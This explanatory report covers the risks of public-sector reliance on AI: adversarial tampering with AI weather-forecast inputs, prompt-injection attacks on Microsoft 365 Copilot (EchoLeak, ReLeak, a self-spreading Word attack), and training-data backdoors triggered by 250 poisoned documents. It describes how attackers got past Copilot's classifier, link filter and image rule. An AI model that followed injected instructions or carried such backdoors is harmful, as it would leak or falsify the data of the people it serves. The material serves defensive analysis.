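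Forecasters could not tell from the disagreement which group to trust. The AI models were right about Isaias, but for a storm stronger than any in the archive, they could be wrong and the physics-based models right. Forecasters used to the AI models being right might then dismiss the physics-based forecast as the usual outlier. The Hurricane Center would need to decide beforehand what evidence, such as an aircraft measuring a pressure outside the range of the training data, should make its staff rely less on the AI models.

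### What the two kinds of model share

The two halves of the hybrid use different methods but start from the same analyses. A forecasting centre produces an analysis by correcting a short forecast from its physics-based model with new observations, a process called data assimilation. NOAA's AI ensemble starts from the physics-based ensemble's analyses. ECMWF's AI model depends mostly on ERA5 for training and on the physics-based system's analyses for its daily forecasts. Google's hurricane model also starts from an ECMWF analysis.

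An error in the analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere's starting state, therefore affects both models in the hybrid. Suppose that 60% of each model's error variance comes from the starting state and the other 40% is independent. The correlation between the two models' errors is then 0.6, and the average of their forecasts has 80% of a single forecast's error variance. Adding more models that start from the same analysis cannot reduce that figure below 60%. Failed satellites, missing balloon measurements and deliberately falsified observations would all be common-cause failures for the whole hybrid.

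Daryl Kleist, deputy director of NOAA's modelling centre, told CBS News that much of the AI models' gain in skill comes from training on analysis data, much of which came from physics-based systems. A network trained on ERA5 can reproduce its errors, including storms that are too weak. Wessel and colleagues found that AI models reproduced the temperature biases of whichever dataset their developers had used, and that the ranking of the models changed with the dataset.

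This dependence makes routine maintenance a possible cause of distribution shift. In April 2026 NOAA proposed upgrading both the GFS and its data assimilation system (National Weather Service, *Soliciting Public Comments through May 15, 2026 on the Proposed Upgrade*, 2026). Better assimilation should help the physics-based forecast, but it also changes the inputs of an AI model tuned to the old system. The effect may be small, but NOAA found that training GraphCast on NOAA's own analyses improved its forecasts, particularly when they started from GFS data, so the source of the analysis matters. ECMWF upgraded its two systems on the same day, 12 May 2026, which at least lets engineers test them together (ECMWF, 2026).

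### If forecasting centres retired their physics models

Neither centre plans to do this. ECMWF says in its *Newsletter No 187* (2026) that it aims to combine the strengths of both approaches. In a study reported by the University of Miami (2026), the AI ensemble often located developing tropical systems more accurately than the physics-based forecasts, but the researchers still recommended it as a complement. The temptation to rely on AI alone will grow if AI models keep outperforming physics-based ones. At the same resolution, adding the AI ensemble raises NOAA's computing for ensemble forecasts by about 9%, while keeping only the AI ensemble would cut it by 91%.

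If a centre switched off its physics-based model completely, it would first lose the starting conditions for its AI forecasts. Today's AI models need a fresh analysis every few hours, and data assimilation needs a short physics-based forecast to produce one. The centre would have to get its analyses from another centre.

A centre could keep running its physics-based model for the short forecasts used in data assimilation and drop the long ones that reach the public. This is the more likely form of retirement because it would save much of the computing without interrupting the AI forecasts. It would also remove the fallback, because nobody would be checking the physics-based model's ten-day forecasts or correcting their biases, and forecasters would gradually lose the habit of reading them.

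A second AI model trained on ERA5 would be a poor substitute, because if a storm were stronger than any in that archive, both models might well forecast the same moderate hurricane, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

Physics-based models can get such storms wrong, as the GFS did with Melissa. But their equations apply to storms of any strength, so a forecast does not depend on a similar storm having occurred before. For the same reason, they can generate realistic cyclones stronger than any on record, which Sun and colleagues suggest adding to the training data of AI models. Giving more weight to the rare storms already in the archive would not help, because none of them are that strong.

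Some of this dependence may be temporary. Wessel and colleagues note that developers have begun to build AI models that forecast directly from observations, without a physics-based analysis. Such a model would make its own errors in estimating the starting state, so its forecasts could be more independent of the physics-based forecast than those of today's AI models. It would still need data from the same satellites, balloons and weather stations.

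## Tampered observations in AI weather forecasting

AI and physics-based forecasts both start from readings collected by about a hundred satellites, along with balloons, ships, aircraft and ground stations. Many countries run these instruments, and no weather service controls them all. In 2025 two research teams, working with copies of the models in a laboratory, showed that small, carefully chosen changes to a model's starting data could make it forecast extreme weather that was not coming. The method seems to have been much cruder in a suspected case of real tampering at a Paris airport in April 2026.

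### How a small change can move a forecast

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly, choosing the change so that it moves a model's output. If x is the original input and f the model, the attacker looks for a change δ that brings the output as close as possible to a target t while staying below a size limit ε:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − t‖² while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate its gradient, which measures how much a small change in each input value would raise or lower the output.

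An attacker's chosen change to a model's inputs has far more effect than random noise of the same size, because all its parts push the output in the same direction. In a toy model that adds up 5 million inputs, random errors of 0.001 up or down mostly cancel, and the total moves by about 2. If an attacker instead raises every input by 0.001, the total moves by 5,000. Weather models are much more complicated than a sum, but they also have millions of inputs, and an attacker can exploit them in a similar way.

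### Fabricated and hidden storms in GenCast

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, an AI ensemble model from Google. They assumed that the attacker had a full copy of the model, which is realistic because developers have published many of the leading models, including ECMWF's AIFS and the GraphCast model that NOAA adapted. To simulate control over one polar-orbiting satellite, they also assumed that the attacker could slightly alter the analysis, the grid of starting values.

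The paper's abstract says the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the percentage in the experiments measures how much noise the attack adds to the grid, not how many readings it changes. The noise is compared with the usual spread of the differences between an analysis and the short forecast that preceded it, and the researchers limited it to 0.25%. Where that spread is 1°C, the tampering could widen it by no more than 0.0025°C, but it could alter values all over the globe.

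Researchers picked 100 large towns and cities at random, and a random date in 2022 for each, then altered the data from two days earlier. To push the forecast past their threshold for extreme weather, they needed noise of about 0.08% on average for heat and wind, and less than 0.05% for rain. At the maximum noise level of 0.25%, the attack added 111 km/h to the forecast wind, 24.6°C to the temperature or 221 mm of rain in 12 hours. An attacker would probably avoid such large effects, because a forecast 25°C warmer than the previous one would make forecasters suspicious.

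The attack could also hide real events. With data from two and a half days before the peak, it removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast for the target region and moved Hurricane Katrina's forecast landfall away from New Orleans. In the altered Amphan forecast, the storm plausibly lost its rain over the sea. The altered forecast for the European heatwave of 2006 was less plausible, with summer temperatures of 5°C to 10°C around the North Sea.

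The researchers tried to detect the attacks with one statistical test, which checks whether the grid contains more noise than normal. Even when the normal level was known exactly, the test caught only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain. It caught 46% to nearly 100% of attacks that used two earlier methods, which need more noise. Looking for extra noise in the finished grid therefore seems a poor defence. However, weather services do much of their checking earlier, on the readings from each instrument.

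### Steering FourCastNet

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, the model that Sun and colleagues had retrained without strong cyclones. Their attacker also knew the model completely and could change its starting conditions. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected in five days.

The attack largely succeeded when there was no limit on the changes, but the researchers acknowledge that a meteorologist could easily spot it. They then restricted the changes to the temperature near the ground and, in a further version, to a patch over South America. Penalties kept the resulting forecasts smooth and within realistic limits. Changing only temperature worked about as well as changing everything. The regional attack altered the forecast for South America but did not produce the intended temperature pattern, possibly because the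 model mixes information from neighbouring areas and dilutes a local change.

Arif and colleagues report that the temperature-only change was 57% as large as random noise that FourCastNet tolerates, and the regional change was 11% as large. These ratios make the changes look smaller than they were, because the noise covers all 20 of the model's variables everywhere on Earth, while the attacks altered one variable, and the regional version altered it only in one patch. The paper's formula implies that the temperature-only version changed the values it altered by about 2.5 times as much as the noise would (0.565 × √20), and the regional version by about twice as much. The researchers ran no detection test, so it is unclear whether either version would escape notice.

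A third study, *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025), changed the predicted track of Hurricane Maria by altering a model's forecast before storm-tracking software read it. To do this, an attacker would presumably already need access to the weather service's computers.

### From a satellite reading to a warning

Imgrund's and Arif's teams both altered a finished grid of weather data. A real attacker would have to alter the readings that go into the grid, and those readings pass through several checks first.

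ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the checks that the centre has used since May. The software discards incomplete reports and applies a blocklist, which includes stations that have recently been unusually noisy or biased. It then compares each remaining reading y with the value y_b that a short forecast from earlier data predicts. The reading is suspect if

(y − y_b)² > k (σ_o² + σ_b²)

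where σ_o and σ_b are the typical errors of the observation and the forecast, and k is a limit set in advance. If both errors are 1°C and k is 9 (an invented value), the software will question a reading only if it is more than 4.2°C from the prediction. This would stop crude falsification but not a change of half a degree.

Data assimilation then blends the remaining readings with the short forecast and gives less weight to outliers. Blending makes an attack harder because it dilutes each source. If one satellite has 1% of the weight at a grid point, an attacker has to shift its reading by 1°C to shift the blended temperature there by 0.01°C. A change too small to notice in the grid may therefore be easy to see in the satellite's own data.

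Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they skipped this stage but consider their limits conservative. They also point out that models which forecast directly from observations would let an attacker calculate the best change to each reading. Timing also makes tampering harder. The attack calculates its changes from the finished grid, which does not exist until after the readings have arrived, so a real attacker would have to work from an estimate. New forecasts also replace old ones every few hours, so the attacker would have to keep tampering until somebody acted on the false forecast.

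ECMWF also monitors each source over time. *Recent developments in the automatic checking of Earth system observations* (Dahoui, Bormann and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that compares each instrument's recent departures from the short forecast with limits based on the past ten days, excluding the last two. For satellites it also uses limits that change only every few months, to catch slow drift. Statistics over many readings reveal shifts that no single reading would. If readings have a random error of 1°C, the average of 10,000 of them has an error of only 0.01°C, so raising them all by 0.1°C would stand out. But if the attacker raises half of them by 0.1°C and lowers the other half by the same amount, the average does not change and the spread grows by only 0.5%, which is within the range of chance. The changes in the GenCast study were balanced in this way.

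This system's alarms also do not identify the cause. In October 2018 it flagged odd readings from a satellite instrument over Antarctica. The instrument was working properly, and the readings resulted from unusually low methane combined with a warm stratosphere. ECMWF has noted that telling a data problem from a model problem takes time and expert knowledge.

After these checks, forecasters can compare the AI forecast with the physics-based one. Imgrund and colleagues doubt that this would help much. If a service consulted the physics-based model only when the AI model predicted something extreme, it would miss a storm that an attacker had hidden from the AI model. This objection does not apply to NOAA or ECMWF, which run both kinds of model routinely. Their second objection, which is harder to answer, is that AI models sometimes predict extremes earlier and better than physics-based ones,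 so a disagreement does not prove an attack. Before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, the two kinds of model disagreed for ordinary reasons, and the AI models were right.

The last check is the duty forecaster, who would probably question a forecast of 5°C in a July heatwave, or a hurricane that vanished from one forecast to the next. She would have much less reason to question the altered Amphan forecast, unless satellite images showed the storm strengthening.

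### Whether physics-based models are safer

Physics-based forecasts are also sensitive to their starting conditions. Small differences grow over several days, which is why forecasting centres run ensembles. ECMWF routinely calculates how much observations contribute to the accuracy of its physics-based forecast, using the same kind of gradient that an attacker would need. Genuine readings therefore measurably affect these forecasts, and falsified readings would too.

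It is less clear how far a small, well-hidden change could shift a physics-based forecast, because both teams tested only AI models. A direct test would be to give the same altered grid to GenCast and to a physics-based model. An attack that exploits quirks of one neural network might have little effect on a model that solves equations of motion and heat. The two forecasts would then diverge, and running both models would be a safeguard. If both forecasts shifted the same way, comparing them would not reveal the attack. Until someone runs this test, the laboratory results are a poor argument for going back to physics-based models alone.

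### What real attackers have done

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers in practice use simple tactics against systems that contain machine learning. In one of its cases, criminals got past a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites used to steal passwords, with simple tricks, some of them decades old. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used gradients, but they acknowledge that it is almost impossible to prove nobody did, since a successful adversarial input may leave no trace.

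Later work mostly agrees. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases. Academics had carried out some of the attacks without malice, and ordinary security measures would have largely dealt with others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient attacks on systems that detect network intrusions, but relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds little. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, does not need gradients either.

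Most of this evidence comes from criminals attacking filters. A spammer can send thousands of variants and see which ones arrive, but such trial and error is almost useless against a weather forecast. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 attempts against a forecast model with 12-hour steps would take about 500 days. However, anyone who downloads a published model can compute its gradients. A criminal has little reason to build such an elaborate attack, but a government that operates its own satellites could falsify their readings without breaking into anything. The record of past attacks is therefore much less reassuring about states than about criminals.

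The suspected tampering in Paris fits the pattern of simple tactics. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that on the evening of 6 April 2026 the temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose to 22°C, after averaging 18°C that afternoon. It reached 22°C again on 15 April. Each time, a user of the betting site Polymarket won a bet on the day's temperature in Paris, worth $14,000 the first time and about $20,000 the second. The weather service, Météo-France, examined the data and inspected the station before complaining to the police, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Weather enthusiasts suggested that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but as of late April investigators had not confirmed a cause.

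No machine-learning model was involved in this case, and anyone who did tamper with the sensor was interested in the reading itself. The case still shows which checks worked. Members of a French weather association, Infoclimat, noticed both spikes and reported them to Météo-France. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an analytics firm found no other station in the area had recorded the spike of 15 April. But the volunteers' first report did not prevent a second spike nine days later. Polymarket then switched to a sensor at Le Bourget airport, so its bets still depend on a single instrument.

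In 2014 intruders compromised four NOAA websites, and satellite image feeds were temporarily unavailable. Arif and colleagues cite this as evidence that the threat is real. The incident does show that intruders can reach a weather service's systems, but staff can see at once that images are missing and that they have to manage without them, whereas falsified data would cause a failure with no visible sign.

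### Rerunning a forecast without a suspect source

Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models until weather services can fully trust their data. NOAA and ECMWF already use such models, and no service can fully trust instruments that other countries run. Using only trusted sources to prevent a rare attack would also make every forecast somewhat worse. Planning for recovery would sacrifice less accuracy. The service needs to be able to find the falsified readings that get through, remove them and quickly produce a new forecast.

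The service first has to know each value's origin, which security engineers call data provenance. ECMWF's database records whether the system used each observation and, if not, why it was rejected. The centre also archives old versions of its blocklist. A digital signature can also prove that nobody has changed a file since the satellite's operator sent it, but not that a reading represents the actual weather. If someone did heat the sensor in Paris, it correctly measured the temperature of the air around it, and a signed file of its readings would have passed the signature check.

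Removing a source of observations is routine. ECMWF may exclude a station while staff investigate large differences between its readings and the model, according to ECMWF's *Interpretation of data selection information*. Staff do not have to prove an attack first, because proof could take weeks and storm warnings must go out sooner.

Repairing the forecast takes more work, because each analysis builds on a short forecast made from the previous one. If a satellite has supplied false readings for five days and the centre makes two analyses a day, engineers may have to return to the last clean analysis and redo the ten that followed. They also need to correct the archive, or the false readings could end up in a later model's training data.

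Rerunning a forecast without one of its data sources can help detect tampering. Suppose the forecast for a city is 39°C with all the data and 28°C without one satellite. About a hundred satellites contribute, so a single one should rarely make that much difference, and the forecaster has good reason to distrust it. If the forecast stays at 39°C, she can check other sources. The test needs judgement because a few sources deserve a large influence, such as an aircraft flying through a hurricane that no other instrument can measure as well.

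The AI forecast takes little computing power in this test. The new analysis takes far more because it needs the physics-based system, and no centre could run a hundred extra analyses every few hours. A quicker check is to start the AI model from another centre's analysis, although the two centres share many of the same satellites, so tampered data could affect both. For a full rerun, the centre would do better to decide beforehand which groups of sources it may need to leave out together, such as all the satellites of one operator, and who has the authority to do so. Leaving out another country's satellites could have diplomatic as well as technical consequences, and a duty forecaster should not have to make that decision during a storm.

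## Office assistants that read hostile text

An attacker needs only a civil servant's email address to put text in front of her AI assistant, whereas falsifying a weather forecast requires access to instruments or their data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, answers an employee's questions by searching the mail and files she can access and passing what it finds to a large language model. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security discovered that a stranger's email could make Copilot leak some of that material to the sender. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

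### How one email could extract internal files

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published accounts. The email looked like normal business correspondence but contained instructions meant for Copilot. The instructions had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a work question and its search retrieved the email along with internal files. The model then followed the instructions and wrote confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent the address, including those details, to the attacker's server.

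Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The victim does have to use Copilot, but most people who have it eventually will.

Microsoft had three safeguards against such an attack. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule allowed images only from approved sites. The researchers worded the email so that the classifier passed it, wrote the link in a form the filter missed, and routed the image request through an approved Microsoft service.

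The safeguards worked in different ways, as Avižienis and colleagues recommend for redundant channels. This protects well against accidents. If each of three safeguards independently misses one harmful message in ten, only one harmful message in a thousand gets past all three. But an attacker can keep rewriting a message until it gets through.

### Five months to a repair

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim's team had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May and then repaired the service on its own servers. The flaw became public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was unusually long, partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft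 and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them.

Customers did not have to install anything, but they had no chance to protect themselves. An office willing to keep outside mail away from Copilot for a few months did not know it had a reason to. The secrecy was still sensible, since an early announcement would also have informed attackers.

Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports no known exploitation. Victims were unlikely to have noticed an attack, because the email told Copilot not to mention it and the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft was better placed to check, because the requests passed through one of its own services, but it did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it had checked.

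### Use in government

Most figures on government use cover generative AI in general, not Copilot specifically. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, 82% said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. The share of employees who use it could be much lower, since an officer could truthfully say yes if only a few teams used it.

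GAO (2025), Congress's auditor, counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. One "use" may be a small pilot or an assistant for a whole department, so these counts are better evidence of growth than of scale. Microsoft had 30 million paid Copilot seats across all its customers by July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*).

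### Why models follow instructions in their data

EchoLeak is an example of prompt injection, an attack that uses instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its view of the problem on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, one of its technical directors. In the post's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a sentence in his CV instructing the model to approve him for interview, and the model may follow it.

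Programmers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language many websites use to send commands to their databases. On a carelessly built site, a visitor can type SQL into the box for her name, and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

A language model has no separate place for data. It receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved emails as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates what is likely to come next:

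P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Developers can mark where an email begins and ends, but the model reads the marks as tokens, like the email itself. Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions between the marks. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions but doesn't guarantee that it won't, whereas parameterized queries prevent a database from executing input as SQL commands.

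David C concludes in a post that developers may well never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it holds the employee's access rights and a stranger can get it to misuse them. The post advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

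This argument is based on how current models work, so it does not rule out a future design that could separate the two. The NCSC is also concerned because of the history of SQL injection. Security specialists knew about it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases that nobody had protected. Governments could likewise come to depend on assistants before anyone has protected them.

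### The flaws that followed

Researchers keep finding new ways to make Copilot leak data. SearchLeak, disclosed in June 2026, exposed emails, files and one-time login codes if the victim clicked a link, and the link was hard to recognise as malicious because it led to a Microsoft address (ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026)). In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described CoSnitch, which also planted false content in Copilot's long-term memory.

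The team that found EchoLeak now works for Cato Networks, which bought Aim. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three more zero-click attacks. Each began with an unread email, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the different routes by which the data left. One attack used an image that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched. Another used a link in a document that Copilot had created and that Microsoft's software later processed. The third used Copilot's ability to run code, in an environment that was supposed to have no network access.

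Each of the three routes existed because Microsoft had given Copilot a useful new ability. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of these routes. Microsoft fixed the flaws 4 to 16 weeks after Cato reported them, faster than it fixed EchoLeak, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

For a public office, an attack that alters documents may be worse than one that steals them. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that hidden text in a Word file can make Copilot change the figures in a report, for example by halving them, and then copy the hidden text into the finished document, so that the next report built from it is infected too. Måløy told Microsoft about the attack in March 2026. Two attempted fixes did not close the underlying flaw, and Constantin reported in July that the attack still worked.

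This failure spreads silently. If staff build two new documents a week from each infected one, a single file becomes 3 after one week, 9 after two and 81 after four. If the office notices in the first week, someone can correct the figures in an afternoon. After four weeks, it has to trace 81 documents and every decision based on them.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a defence by running a fixed list of attacks with and without it. Microsoft researchers used this method to test marking outside text so that the model could recognise it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reported that the share of successful attacks fell from more than 50% to less than 2%. In August 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a smaller reduction, from 23.6% to 11.2%, for safeguards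 on an assistant that operates a web browser.

Real attackers change their approach when it fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues imitated them by attacking 12 published defences, including Microsoft's marking method, and adapting each attack to the defence it faced. They used both automated search and attacks devised by people. In the original evaluations, attackers had success rates near zero against most of the defences, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adapted attacks.

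A low figure from a fixed test mainly shows how well a defence handles older attacks. David C warns that blocking known phrases is especially weak because there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction.

Even without adapting, an attacker can simply try again. If each email succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each malicious email has a 23.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 99.5%. At 11.2% per email, it is 91%. To keep it below 1%, the defence would have to hold the success rate per email to about 0.05%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which overstates the risk if all 20 emails use the same trick and understates it if the attacker learns from each one.

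Attacks on office assistants are easy to practise. Anyone can buy a Copilot subscription and test them on their own mailbox, whereas someone tampering with weather observations has to wait hours for each new forecast. This limits the NCSC's advice to watch for failed attempts while an attacker refines the method, because the failures may all take place in an account that the targeted office cannot see.

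### Backdoors from 250 documents

An attacker can also try to influence a model before anyone installs it, by publishing web pages that its developer will collect as training data. This is called data poisoning. One aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoor is a dormant fault that an ordinary acceptance test will miss, because the testers do not know the trigger.

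Researchers had generally assumed that to poison a model, an attacker must control a certain percentage of its training data, which for a large model would be a great deal of text. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in the largest poisoning experiment until then (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

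The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of a normal text, a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

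To measure the attack's success, the researchers added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and calculated the increase in perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's continuations were, token by token. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

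For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker who needed 0.1%, as an earlier study had assumed, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

However, the models only produced gibberish, a harmless behaviour that the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. A stranger who knew the trigger could make such an assistant useless for any task that involved reading his email, but staff would notice at once. An assistant that quietly approved certain claims would be far more dangerous. Anthropic considers it unclear whether so few documents would be enough to teach a more complex behaviour or to affect larger models.

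The team did produce harmful behaviour in a separate experiment on fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that shapes a model's conduct. They trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with dangerous requests whenever a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But this attacker wrote both the requests and the model's answers. Someone who writes to a benefits office controls only the letters, so an office that fine-tunes a model on its correspondence is less exposed than the result might suggest, provided its own staff write the answers.

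Researchers also do not know whether a backdoor planted in the first stage survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In another test, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic regards poisoning as somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because developers can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it. An agency that buys a finished model cannot inspect the training data and has to rely on its supplier. Reinstalling an earlier version may not remove a backdoor, since both versions may have been trained on the same poisoned pages.

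### Limiting what a compromised assistant can do

If nobody can guarantee that an assistant will ignore hostile text, its operators can plan on the assumption that it will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. Ordinary software outside the model then has to limit what the assistant can do.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls three conditions for data theft the "lethal trifecta": the system has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send information out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

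EchoLeak and ReLeak suggest that the outward channel is not the easiest to remove, although it looks that way. Microsoft had restricted images, links and network access, but researchers found an approved service or a background process that would still carry the data. Much of a benefits office's work is also writing to people outside, and an ordinary reply to a claimant can contain another claimant's details.

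Restricting access to private data is more dependable. The principle of least privilege gives each part of a system only the access it needs for its current task. David C recommends a simple version from a discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. In the benefits office, an assistant reading a claimant's email could open only that claimant's file. A hostile email could then expose little beyond its supposed sender's information. The office would still have to verify the sender, since an impostor could write in a claimant's name.

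Reddy and Gujral similarly suggest that an assistant should answer from internal sources and include outside material only when the employee asks for it. But internal documents can also carry hostile text, as Måløy's Word files did. A safer system would label each piece of text with its original source and keep that label when someone copies the text into a new document.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built a system of this kind, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model turns the employee's request into a short program without seeing any outside text. A second model reads the emails but cannot use tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks the origin of every value and refuses forbidden combinations, such as sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email. This design protects the sequence of actions even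 if an email completely fools the second model. It does not guarantee that the second model reports the email's contents correctly, so a halved figure could still get through.

Some actions need a person's approval. For the benefits office, these might include changing a bank account, sending a file outside the office and deleting a record. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and attachment, taken from the software that will carry out the action, because a compromised assistant could describe a theft as a routine reply. The list of actions that need approval has to be short, because a caseworker who must confirm every image and search will soon approve them all without reading.

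### Logs and a way to undo

After an attack, the office has to find out what the assistant did. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool it uses. Suppose an employee has access to 40,000 files and the assistant retrieved 12 of them while it was under an attacker's control. A log would let the office warn just the people named in those 12 files instead of having to treat all 40,000 as exposed.

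The logs contain the same confidential material as the files, so they need the same protection. The supplier will also hold some of them. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, succeeded in all of its discoverers' repeated tests. It sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the victim's own network could have missed it completely. A public office needs a contract that gives it quick access to the supplier's records.

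An office can recover altered documents if it has kept the originals. It can let the assistant work only on copies, save every version, and show staff which figures have changed before they accept a draft. A short delay on outgoing messages gives someone time to cancel them. Leaked data cannot be recalled, so nearly all the protection for secrets has to come before a leak.

The fallback is unusually simple, at least for now. If the office switches the assistant off, staff can search their own mail and write their own summaries, though more slowly. This works only if someone has the authority to switch it off and the office has not cut the staff time that the assistant was supposed to save.

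### The cost, and whether better models will remove it

These restrictions make assistants less useful. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, the protected system completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an unprotected one. That seems an acceptable loss for a government department, although the tasks were simulated and real office staff may ask for things that fit the design less well.

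Excluding outside mail has a greater drawback, because Copilot would then miss relevant information, as Reddy and Gujral acknowledge. This might hardly matter for a team that writes internal policy, but a benefits office deals mainly with letters from outside, and an assistant that cannot read them is of little use.

Better models might make some of these restrictions unnecessary. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting solution could come from models that distinguish instructions from data more reliably, or from mandatory safeguards in the applications around them. A hard boundary between instructions and data may not be essential. A human clerk reads both in the same way, yet she rarely forwards confidential files because a letter tells her to. A model that understood its job as well as she does might be equally safe.

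The comparison with a clerk leaves out scale. An email that fools one copy of a model will probably fool many others on the same day, whereas a confidence trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next. The result is a common-cause failure across every department that uses the product. Assistants are also gaining abilities as models improve, so the damage from each successful attack may grow faster than the number of successful attacks falls.

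Faisal's account of ReLeak is evidence against relaxing the restrictions now, since it concerns a product that Microsoft had spent more than a year strengthening after EchoLeak. It is weaker evidence about the best available models, because the attacks also exploited ordinary flaws in the software around the model. A more direct test would be to give skilled attackers their own copy of an assistant and three months to break it, the time Aim's team spent on Copilot. If they failed, an office could first lift restrictions on work it can undo, such as drafting internal documents, and keep them on payments and confidential files.

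## Welfare fraud detection in Amsterdam and Michigan

When a model used in benefits decisions is switched off, people usually take over its work. In 2023 Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Within months the city found that it did no better than caseworkers and gave the work back to them. Michigan used software to accuse unemployed people of fraud from October 2013 to August 2015, mostly without anyone reviewing the case, and the state took two more years to establish how many of the findings were wrong.

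Michigan's system, MiDAS, did not use machine learning. It followed rules, or "logic trees", that officials had written, and a federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The comparison is still useful because the harm came from a lack of human oversight, which can happen just as easily with a learned model.

### How Smart Check worked

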